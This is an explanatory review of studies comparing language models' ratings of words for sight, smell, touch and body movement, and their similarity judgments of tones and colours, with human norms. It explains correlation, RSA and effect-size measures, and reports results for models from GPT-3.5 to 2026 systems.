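# How closely text-only language models reproduce human sensory and sensorimotor judgments

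## What do the studies measure, and how is a model compared with people?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next word. A text-only model learns from writing alone, without images, sound or any record of a moving body. It can still answer questions about how strongly people experience "thunder" by hearing, or which part of the body they use to "kick". Researchers can compare its answers with norms, which are volunteers' average ratings of words on numerical scales. Psychologists have collected and published norms for decades, largely so that other researchers could choose words for experiments.

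The comparison interests psychologists because two accounts of meaning lead to different predictions. *Sensorimotor distance* (Wingfield and Connell, 2022) describes both. On the grounded account, thinking of a concept involves partly replaying the perception and action that went with it, so a system that has never smelled or kicked anything ought to fall short of people, especially on the concepts most closely tied to the body. On the distributional account, words have similar meanings when people use them in similar contexts. For example, "helicopter" and "airplane" both appear near "pilot" and "sky". A model trained on enough text should therefore come close to human judgments, even about the senses. Both accounts can be partly true. *Sensorimotor distance* gives the example of a helicopter and a bee, which people can perceive as alike although the two words appear in different contexts.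 *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) reports that current theories increasingly include both language and bodily experience, so the dispute is about how much each contributes. It adds that if language already encodes rich sensory information, the two sources are harder to separate. In that case, a high score from a text-only model would not refute the grounded account, since people with bodily experience wrote the text.

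### The human ratings

Most of the studies use one set of norms, published in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019). For these norms, 3,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated 39,707 English words and two-word phrases on eleven properties, called dimensions. The six sensory dimensions are sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensation from inside the body, such as hunger or a racing heart). The five motor dimensions cover action with the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the head (excluding the mouth) and the torso.

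Raters saw one word at a time, in capitals, at the end of the question "To what extent do you experience". They rated it from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly) on every scale before moving on to the next word. Sensory and motor ratings came from separate surveys. The motor survey showed a small human figure beside each label, with the relevant body part highlighted. Raters could tick a box to skip a word they did not know.

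Lynott and colleagues split their 40,000-word vocabulary into lists, nearly all of them 58 words long. A typical list had 48 new words, five calibration words and five control words. The calibration words came first and showed raters the range of the scale. In the sensory survey, for example, "account" is weak on every sense, "echo" is strong on one and "liquid" is strong on several. The control words, among them "honey", "noisy" and "republic", were scattered through the rest of the list to catch careless raters. The team threw out 72 completed lists because the rater claimed not to know a control word or gave control ratings that had almost no relation to earlier ones. Words in the final set have an average of 18 sensory and 19 motor ratings, and at least ten of each.

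People rated "perfume" by reading the word and drawing on what they knew or remembered, without smelling anything, so a model and a human rater start from the same input. The average word scores 2.90 for sight but only 0.39 for smell and 0.32 for taste. Most words therefore score near zero for smell and taste, where a tenth of a point can move a word past thousands of others in rank.

A poor match on smell means little without something to compare it with. That is the job of the Glasgow norms. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, gathered ratings of 5,553 words on nine dimensions from 829 native speakers around the University of Glasgow, about 33 ratings to a word. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, kept seven of the nine as their non-sensory comparison:

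- valence: how good or bad the thing is
- arousal: how exciting or calming
- dominance: how much control the word makes one feel
- size: how big, for ideas as well as objects
- gender: how strongly people associate it with male or female behaviour
- concreteness: how far the senses can experience it
- imageability: how easily one can picture it

The first three scales run from 1 to 9 and the others from 1 to 7. Xu and colleagues dropped familiarity, which they thought had less to do with meaning, and the age at which a person learned the word, which doesn't make sense as a question for a model.

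"Non-sensory" is a loose label for this group, as the definition of concreteness shows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the dimensions only by whether the question names a particular sense or body part. The Glasgow raters averaged about 22 years of age and were 72% female, while the Lancaster raters averaged about 35 and were fairly evenly split by sex. Glasgow also has nearly twice as many ratings per word. Averages over more people are steadier, so a model might match the Glasgow ratings somewhat better for that reason alone. These points matter for interpreting Xu and colleagues' main result, that the match is weaker for the sensory dimensions than for the non-sensory ones, and weaker still for the motor dimensions.

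### Putting the questions to a model

Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in May and June 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are text-only, while GPT-4 and Gemini are vision-language models, trained on images as well as text. For the sensory and motor questions, the team took the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms and divided them into 93 lists modelled on the Lancaster lists, with the same calibration and control words. The prompt explained a dimension in much the same way as the human instructions, listed the words, and asked for replies in the form "word – rating". The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. They ran the full procedure four times on each model, shuffling the order of words and dimensions, and averaged the results.

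The Lancaster question written for people asks to what extent "you" experience a word. When given this wording, the model kept replying that it had no biological body and so could not experience anything by sensing or moving. Xu and colleagues therefore changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience", and made the same change to the Glasgow questions for consistency.

This changes the task substantially, because human raters report on themselves while the model now reports on people in general. Xu and colleagues answer that the model still draws on its own internal representations, which come from text that people wrote, so its ratings reflect a collective human concept. That seems a good answer if the aim is to learn what text contains about experience, but it is weaker if the aim is to treat the model as one more participant, because the model was asked a different question.

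Other departures from the human procedure are smaller. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 could not accept images, so the prompts for all four models described the five body parts in words instead of showing them. People rated one word on every scale before seeing the next, whereas each prompt gave the models a list of words to rate on one dimension. PaLM 2 did not return ratings for several lists, so its sensory scores cover 2,474 words instead of 4,442.

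### Tests that do not use word ratings

A similarity judgment is a rating of how alike two stimuli are, such as two colours or two tones. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave this task to GPT models for pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. In the pitch experiment, people listened to two tones, while the models were given the frequencies as text. Colours were given as hex codes, the strings that web pages use for colours (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt contained the kind of stimulus, a request for a similarity rating between 0 and 1, three example pairs with their human ratings, and finally the target pair with a blank for its rating. Marjieh and colleagues collected ten model ratings for every pair, averaged them and correlated the averages with the human judgments.

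In these comparisons, people judge things they actually perceive, rather than words such as "perfume". But the model is given a frequency or a hex code, which is already a number, so it might work out some of the similarity by arithmetic. Marjieh and colleagues ran controls for this. They also argue that such scores give a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, since people's experience of language is richer than written text and their learning presumably involves more than predicting words. If they are right, a model's success shows that language contains the information, though a failure may be due only to the particular model and prompt.

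The remaining kind of test uses a model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers by which it represents words, instead of its answers to questions. Researchers fit a statistical rule that predicts human ratings from the embeddings of some words, then test how well it predicts the ratings of others. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* lists several studies that predicted concreteness or sensorimotor ratings this way, with varying success. The method avoids the trouble over "you" and "human beings". But because the rule is fitted to human ratings, a good prediction shows only that the embeddings contain the information, not that the model would use it in an answer.

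### Scoring the match

The commonest score is the Spearman correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two sets of ratings put items in the same order. One ranks the words by the human ratings, ranks them again by the model's, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each word. With n words and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the model and people put the items in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so a model that rates everything one point too high is not penalized. Xu and colleagues call a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 or more large.

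The Spearman correlation compares one dimension at a time, so it can miss how similar two items are overall. Xu and colleagues give the example of pasta and roses, which may both rate high on smell, although people would say that pasta is more like noodles. To capture overall similarity, they use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by the distances between the same items in each. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method for neuroscience, where it is hard to match the units of a computer model to locations in a brain, because comparing distances makes that matching unnecessary. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe three steps: obtain a pattern of numbers for each item, tabulate the dissimilarity of every pair of items, and correlate one system's table with the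 other's.

In Xu and colleagues' version, the pattern for a word is its ratings within one domain, which has seven non-sensory, six sensory or five motor dimensions. They put all dimensions on a common scale by z-scoring (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation), then measure the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between words. They then compute the Spearman correlation between the two tables of distances.

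The ratings below are invented. They show how far the two scores can part company.

| Word | Hearing: person | Hearing: model | Touch: person | Touch: model | Taste: person | Taste: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thunder | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| spoon | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| bread | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The person and the model both rank the words for hearing in the order thunder, soup, spoon, bread. Their rankings also match for touch and for taste, so the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1 on all three dimensions.

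For the person, thunder and soup differ by 3 on hearing, 3 on touch and 4 on taste, so the distance between them is √(9 + 9 + 16) = 5.8. For the model, they differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is √(1 + 1 + 4) = 2.4.

| Pair | Distance: person | Rank | Distance: model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup–spoon | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| spoon–bread | 2.4 | 2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| soup–bread | 3.0 | 3 | 6.4 | 5 |
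| thunder–soup | 5.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| thunder–spoon | 6.4 | 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| thunder–bread | 8.7 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 |

Four pairs differ by two ranks each, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the RSA score is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. Z-scoring would not change the score, because the numbers in this example have the same spread on every dimension. The person groups soup and spoon with bread, while the model groups them with thunder, a difference that can't be seen in any single column.

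RSA can also be high when the Spearman correlations are low. Suppose a model copied the person's ratings exactly but swapped those for hearing and touch. The distances between words would stay the same, so RSA would be a perfect 1, while the Spearman correlations for hearing and touch would both be −1. Because RSA compares only these distances, a high score doesn't show that the model assigned the ratings to the right senses.

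The two scores in Xu and colleagues' study also can't be compared directly. Their main Spearman correlations compare the model's average ratings with the average ratings of many people, while their RSA compares the model's average ratings with those of one person at a time. One person's ratings are noisier than an average, so the RSA scores would be lower even if the model matched people equally well on both measures.

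A third measure, cosine distance, compares a model's ratings of a single word across all the senses with people's ratings of it. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of ratings, so it is 0 when the lists have the same proportions. In the invented table, the distance is 0 for thunder and 0.23 for soup. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) uses this measure on word ratings from GPT models and compares each model's distance from people with the distance between one human rater and another, since people's ratings also differ.

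## Which senses and body parts do models' word ratings match best and worst?

The most detailed answer comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested four models. Three of them, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, fit the split described in the article's title well: models without bodily experience recover the non-sensory features of concepts but not the sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 is an exception, because it matched people better on vision, touch and hand action than on two of the non-sensory dimensions. Models from 2026 have done better still on the senses, though perhaps not on movement.

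### Correlations with average human ratings

The main scores are Spearman correlations between each model's average ratings and people's. The table combines figures from the final article and an earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023). The earlier version covers only the two GPT models, but it gives several correlations that the final article shows only in a chart. A dash marks a correlation that neither version gives as a number.

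| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Touch | – | 0.76 |
| Hand/arm | – | 0.66 |
| Foot/leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

For GPT-3.5, the median correlation was 0.64 on the non-sensory dimensions and 0.35 on the sensory and motor ones. For GPT-4, the medians were 0.77 and 0.57.

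Xu and colleagues compared each of the 7 non-sensory dimensions with each of the 11 sensory or motor ones, for a total of 77 pairs. The non-sensory dimension had the higher correlation in 65 pairs for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM 2 and all 77 for Gemini. Chance would give about half, and the difference between the two groups is statistically significant for every model.

The models match people less well on the senses and the body, but "not recovered" is too strong a description of GPT-4's results. Its median correlation for the sensory and motor dimensions is above 0.50, the threshold Xu and colleagues use for a large correlation. Its correlations for vision and touch are also well above those for arousal and dominance, two features that count as recovered.

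GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, so the title's claim about models "without grounding" may not apply to it. But Gemini had also learned from images, and its sensory ratings were about as far from people's as those of the text-only PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model released in December 2024, performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion, since DeepSeek-V3 still struggled with the finer sensory and motor features. The result also shows that a text-only model can do much better than the two text-only models in their main comparison.

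### One model against one person

A correlation of 0.66 for hand action is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with each other. In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues therefore correlated one person's ratings with another's, for many pairs of people, and one person's ratings with those from a single run of a model. They then checked whether the model–person correlations were lower than the person–person ones.

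They report the difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values:

d = (average person–person correlation − average model–person correlation) / standard deviation

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.50 on average, a model's and a person's correlate at 0.40, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d is 1. A d of 0 means the model's ratings match a person's as closely as another person's do, and a negative d means they match more closely. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

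| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Dominance | −0.53 | −0.59 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Size | −0.30 | −0.61 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gender | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Concreteness | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
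| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Hand/arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Head | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Foot/leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Mouth/throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |
| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

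GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini fell short of the human benchmark on all eleven sensory and motor dimensions. For GPT-4, Xu and colleagues found no credible shortfall on four of the six senses (vision, touch, taste and interoception) or on two of the five body parts (hand/arm and head). GPT-4 fell far short on hearing and slightly short on smell, mouth, torso and foot.

Across all four models, the ratings passed this test in 16 of 28 cases for the non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 for the sensory ones and 2 of 20 for the motor ones. Xu and colleagues present this decline as a growing divergence from people. But GPT-4 accounts for all six sensory and motor passes, so the count depends as much on which models were tested as on the senses.

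GPT-4's passes should also count for somewhat less, because the test is easier to pass on the Lancaster dimensions. Few people in the Lancaster data rated enough of the same words, so Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each body part, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow dimension. With as many pairs as the Glasgow dimensions have, even a tiny shortfall is enough to fail the test. PaLM 2 failed on dominance, a Glasgow dimension, with a d of 0.08, while GPT-4 passed on interoception, a Lancaster dimension, with a d of 0.11. Only vision, touch and hand action, where d is negative, look like safe passes.

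Matching a single person is also a modest achievement, since individual ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, then by the usual formula for noisy measurements, a model that reproduced the average of a very large crowd would correlate at √0.40, or 0.63, with each person. A model that correlates at 0.63 with that average would correlate at 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40 with each person, the same as another human rater. GPT-4 can therefore match individual raters on a dimension without closely matching the average.

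The individual comparison also changes the order of the domains. According to the article's abstract, models are least similar to people in the motor domain. But if one averages the d values in the table, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini fall further short of human agreement on the senses (by 1.8, 3.9 and 3.9) than on the body parts (by 1.1, 1.7 and 1.9). Their shortfalls are largest for taste and smell. GPT-4's average shortfall is 0.1 for both the senses and the body parts.

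A likely reason is that people agree less about actions. If two people's ratings for the torso barely correlate, a model can't do much worse than a person, however bad its ratings are. The low motor correlations therefore reflect both poor model ratings and disagreement among people.

The problem is acute for head action, where GPT-4's d is almost zero, which suggests a good match, but its ratings varied widely between runs. Xu and colleagues measured agreement among each model's four runs using a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for taste, 0.83 for smell and 0.80 for touch, but 0.44 for the torso and only 0.36 for the head. With so little agreement, GPT-4 can hardly be distinguishing reliably between words that involve the head and words that don't. The question is probably vague for both people and GPT-4, since "head excluding mouth" could cover nodding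 at someone, looking at a painting or thinking about a sum.

GPT-3.5's ratings were inconsistent from run to run, with agreement between runs of 0.28 to 0.55 for the senses and 0.20 to 0.30 for the body parts. Its runs agreed at 0.93 on valence, so the procedure does not always produce inconsistent ratings.

### Similarity between words

Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare the overall pattern of similarities between words. GPT-4's average score was 0.45 in the non-sensory domain, 0.45 in the sensory domain and 0.25 in the motor domain. GPT-3.5's averages were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.13. Xu and colleagues report that the GPT models did significantly worse in the sensory domain than in the non-sensory one, but the difference is about 0.02 and comes from GPT-3.5. The drop to the motor domain is about ten times as large.

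The Google models scored 0.27 and 0.35 in the non-sensory domain and between 0.01 and 0.14 in the sensory and motor domains, with no significant difference between those two. In the GPT models, the drop comes between the sensory and motor domains instead. Neither family's RSA results therefore fully show the steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor that the article presents as its main finding.

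GPT-4's motor ratings also look worse under RSA than in the individual correlations. This may be partly because RSA combines all five body parts with equal weight after z-scoring, so unsteady ratings for the head and torso add noise to the distances even where the hand ratings are good.

### Missing ratings, concrete words and a second set of norms

PaLM 2's results are the least reliable. Because of missing ratings, they cover little more than half of the words for the senses, but 4,095 of the 4,442 for the body parts. If the missing words differ from the rest, the scores could be too high or too low. The missing ratings also suggest that PaLM 2 had trouble with the format of the task. A model that gives ratings to the wrong words in a list of 58 will get low correlations regardless of what it has learned about a sense such as smell.

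Xu and colleagues also tested whether concreteness could explain the results. Words for physical objects tend to have strong sensory ratings and abstract words weak ones, so a model might do well or badly on a sense merely because of how it handles these two kinds of word. When they recomputed every correlation with concreteness held constant, the new values correlated with the originals at 0.93, so the pattern across dimensions remained.

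Xu and colleagues then sorted the words by concreteness, divided them into groups of 100 and tested whether models matched people better as concreteness increased. They found no overall effect, though models may match people better on concrete words in the sensory domain. In the earlier version, they had split the words at the midpoint instead and found lower correlations for abstract words. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.56 for abstract words and 0.65 for concrete words. In both versions, models matched people less well on the sensory and motor dimensions than on the others.

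Xu and colleagues tested whether the models' answers held up on other questionnaires by having them give ratings for older norms on similar properties. No other norms ask exactly the Lancaster questions, so for touch and hand action the researchers used ratings of grasping from norms for 559 object concepts. GPT-4's grasping ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, far above the 0.66 for hand action in the Lancaster norms.

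The grasping question is simpler than the Lancaster one. It concerns one familiar action, and the words all name objects, so much of the variation is between things like spoons and things like houses. For the Lancaster norms, people rated how much they experience any word, including "republic", through any action of the hand. GPT-4's moderate score there may reflect the breadth of the question more than ignorance of what hands do. In the same check, Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 on the Glasgow norms to 0.15 on the alternative ones, which is a reason not to read much into any one of its scores.

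### Ambiguous words in sentences

A rating of a single word doesn't show which meaning the rater had in mind. "Market" may bring to mind fish stalls or share prices, which would affect its rating for smell. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, avoided this problem by asking GPT-4 to rate words in sentences. The human ratings came from a set of 112 ambiguous words, each in four short sentences (448 in total). People rated the word in bold on the eleven Lancaster dimensions. GPT-4 received nearly the same instructions, with a separate prompt for each sentence and dimension.

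*Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, published by Trott and Benjamin Bergen in August 2026, reports correlations from 0.45 to 0.75 across the dimensions, with higher values for perception than for action. Trott and Bergen offer two explanations for the difference. Written language may carry more information about how things look or smell than about how people move, or people may agree less about action. Their data support the second explanation at least in part, since one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.64 for perception but only 0.47 to 0.50 for action. In some cases, GPT-4 came closer to the human average than individual people did, much as it had with the Lancaster words.

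Trott and Bergen also tested whether the dimensions are related to each other in GPT-4's ratings as they are in people's. In human ratings, words that score high on smell usually score high on taste as well, and words for actions with the legs often involve the torso. Trott and Bergen computed the correlation between every pair of dimensions, once from the human ratings and once from GPT-4's. The two resulting tables correlated at 0.88. In GPT-4's ratings, the correlation was 0.81 between smell and taste, 0.64 between taste and the mouth, and 0.61 between the legs and the torso.

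The largest errors are in nearly the same areas where the ratings of single words were weakest. GPT-4's correlation between head action and hand action was 0.36 higher than people's, and its correlation between touch and the legs was 0.26 higher. It seems to have a good general sense of which experiences belong together, but to be less able to tell which body part does what.

The agreement with Xu and colleagues is useful because the procedures differ so much. Each of Trott's prompts contained one sentence and one dimension, with no list of words, yet GPT-4 again did better on the senses. However, both studies used the same model. Trott and Bergen regard GPT-4's results as a lower bound that newer models could plausibly exceed.

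### Models from 2024 to 2026

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on the six Lancaster senses and seven Glasgow dimensions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and six smaller models with published weights, including Google's Gemma 2 and three versions of Meta's Llama. They left out the body parts because the instructions for human raters include pictures, which most of these models could not process.

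They kept the word "you" and made few other changes to the questions people had answered, and they asked about one word at a time. They averaged all the ratings on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking its single most likely answer. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 4 and 0.3 to a rating of 5, the score is 4.3.

All eight models matched human ratings less closely on the senses than on the Glasgow dimensions. GPT-4o did best, but its correlations were far below the 0.8 to 1.0 that Conde and colleagues consider ideal. The models matched human ratings slightly better on smell than on the other senses. Models trained on images did no better on vision than the other models.

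The smaller models sometimes made errors that no person would make. People gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) gave it 0.01. It seems unlikely that a model trained on so much text never learned that lemons have a taste, so an error like this probably comes from how the model handled the question.

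*Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (December 2025) describes a smaller test with 385 words and four models. The correlations with the Lancaster ratings were moderately strong, though weaker on average than those for other word properties. The more recent models matched human ratings more closely.

The newest results come from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It compared them with human ratings of 751 nouns from a 2017 study by Troche, Crutch and Reilly, not with the Lancaster norms. People in that study rated from 1 to 7 how much they related each word to each of 14 dimensions. Five of these are sensory (colour, visual form, touch, hearing, and taste and smell together), and only one, self-motion, concerns movement. *The Grounding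 Gap* scores models by Pearson correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks.

| Model | Sensory | Self-motion | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
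| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The strongest models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now all match people better on the sensory dimensions than on the social one, or on emotion and thought. Matching people on the senses doesn't require training on images, since the text-only model Qwen3 8B reached 0.81.

Larger models matched human sensory ratings much better. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the sensory score rose from about zero with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from −0.16 with 8 billion to 0.73 with 70 billion. The social scores changed much less. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can rate perceptual content as well as people once they are large enough. That claim depends on the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation a model could reach given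 how much human raters disagree. Averaged over all 14 dimensions, the ceiling is about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. The best model's overall score of 0.76 is clearly below the first value and almost at the second. This discrepancy matters less for the senses, because the best sensory averages are close to 0.91, the highest ceiling in the appendix for any single dimension (visual form).

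Chlapanis and colleagues call movement (self-motion) a persistent weakness that larger models do not overcome. In the Llama family, the movement score fell slightly with model size, from 0.53 to 0.50.

This is weak evidence about the body, though. Self-motion is a single dimension, and Troche and colleagues' analysis groups it with emotion, morality and thought, not with the senses. The phrase is also ambiguous, since it could mean moving oneself or things that move by themselves, such as animals. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model has learned so much more about movement. Different readings of the question would better explain the spread in scores, but Chlapanis and colleagues did not test this.

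A model can evidently give human-like ratings when asked about a particular sense and still not bring up sensory experience where people would. In another experiment, models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and the researchers counted how many were sensory or motor. People are consistent about which words call up such properties, so the estimated ceiling for a model's correlation with them was 0.97. The actual correlation was 0.33 for GPT-5.4, 0.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.20 for Opus 4.6, and larger models did no better.

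Other recent work has less detail on the separate senses. Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* describes a University of Osaka study in which several models rated 695 words that children learn early. Their ratings correlated relatively strongly with human ratings on properties such as concreteness, socialness and arousal.

All of these tests used English words. Similar tests could be run in Dutch and French, which have norms for sensory experience. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but think their results may carry over to other languages, because French and German movement verbs produce similar activity in the brain's motor areas. That evidence comes from people, so it doesn't show how much a model learns from a language with less written text.

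### How the studies compare

The table sets the dimensions side by side. "Level" means that Xu and colleagues found no credible shortfall from the agreement between two people.

| Dimension | GPT-4 on single words, 2023 (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4 on words in sentences, 2024 (Trott) | Eight models, 2025 (Conde and colleagues) | Strongest models, 2026 (Chlapanis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
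| Vision | 0.76; level | Senses higher than actions | Low; no gain from images | Part of a sensory average above 0.8 |
| Touch | 0.76; level | Same | Low | Same average |
| Taste | Level | Same | Low | Same average, joined with smell |
| Interoception | Level | Same | Low | Not tested |
| Smell | Slightly behind | Same | Low, but the best sense | Same average, joined with taste |
| Hearing | Far behind | Same | Low | Same average |
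| Hand/arm | 0.66; level | Actions lower than senses | Not tested | Not tested |
| Head | Level, but unstable | Same | Not tested | Not tested |
| Foot/leg | 0.58; slightly behind | Same | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mouth/throat | Slightly behind | Same | Not tested | Not tested |
| Torso | Slightly behind | Same | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-motion | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | −0.06 to 0.58 |

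The studies disagree most about vision. Xu and colleagues found that it was one of the two senses GPT-4 matched best, and that GPT-4 matched it much better than GPT-3.5 did, a gain they link to training on images. Conde and colleagues found low correlations for vision even with GPT-4o, which is newer and was also trained on images. The newer model is unlikely to have less information about what things look like, so the difference in procedure is the more likely cause. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 whole lists that began with five calibration words and asked about "human beings", whereas Conde and colleagues gave a single word with nothing to compare it with and asked about "you". Without calibration words, the prompt gives no standard for how visible something must be to rate a 4 rather than a 3. Most words name things that are visible to some degree, so small shifts in that standard can reorder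 many of them.

A model's score for smell depends on which correlation is used. Spearman correlation gives as much weight to the order of the many nearly odourless words as to the gap between "perfume" and "algebra". Pearson correlation depends more on the few words with high ratings, and Conde and colleagues found that it was considerably higher for both smell and taste. A model can therefore identify the strong-smelling words correctly and still get a low Spearman score.

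Hearing is GPT-4's worst sense by a wide margin in Xu and colleagues' individual comparison, but it doesn't stand out in the other studies. The poor result may be specific to one model or one set of words. There is broader evidence of a weakness in movement, which appears in GPT-4's correlations for single words, in its RSA scores and in Trott's sentences. But people also disagree most about the movement dimensions, and GPT-4 did very well on a definite question such as whether a thing can be grasped.

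## Can models judge how alike two colours or two sounds are?

Models can judge similarity very well for simple tones, fairly well for colours, and less well for speech sounds, tastes and musical instruments. Most of the evidence comes from Marjieh and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and two text-only models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Six kinds of stimuli

The models rated pairs of stimuli described in text, and the team compared the models' average ratings with the human data. The table shows the best Pearson correlation for each kind of stimulus.

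| Domain | Stimuli | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

On pitch, loudness and colour, all three models scored above 0.6, so a model can get a long way on these without seeing images.

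Marjieh and colleagues collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants, so they could check how well people agree. They split the raters at random into two halves, correlated the two halves' average ratings, and corrected for the smaller size of each half. This split-half reliability was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. GPT-4 scored close to that, at 0.92 and 0.57, and the team describes its performance as on par with people's.

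That description is fair if the comparison is with a second group of raters of the same size. But a model that reproduced the average of a very large group would score higher, at 0.97 (√0.95) on pitch and 0.79 (√0.63) on consonants. GPT-4 is near this limit for pitch and well below it for consonants.

The loudness score is less impressive than it looks. The human data come from a 1978 experiment that recorded how often people mistook one tone for another. To turn such mistakes into similarities, one takes the probability p(x,y) that a person identifies x as y, and computes

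similarity = √( p(x,y) × p(y,x) / ( p(x,x) × p(y,y) ) ).

If people identify each of two tones correctly 80% of the time and mistake it for the other 20%, the similarity is √(0.04/0.64), or 0.25. People confuse tones more often when their loudness is closer. A model given two decibel values can therefore come close to human similarity scores by subtracting one value from the other, which requires no knowledge of hearing.

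No such shortcut exists for taste, where the stimuli included salt, a salt substitute, sugar, an artificial sweetener, quinine (which is bitter) and mixtures such as quinine with sugar. The human data again come from people trying to tell flavours apart, whereas the model was asked how similar two flavours are. The score is also uncertain, because ten flavours make only 45 pairs and the published range of 0.48 to 0.61 reflects only variation in the model's ratings. A different choice of flavours could well change the score by more than that.

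### How ratings become a colour wheel and a pitch spiral

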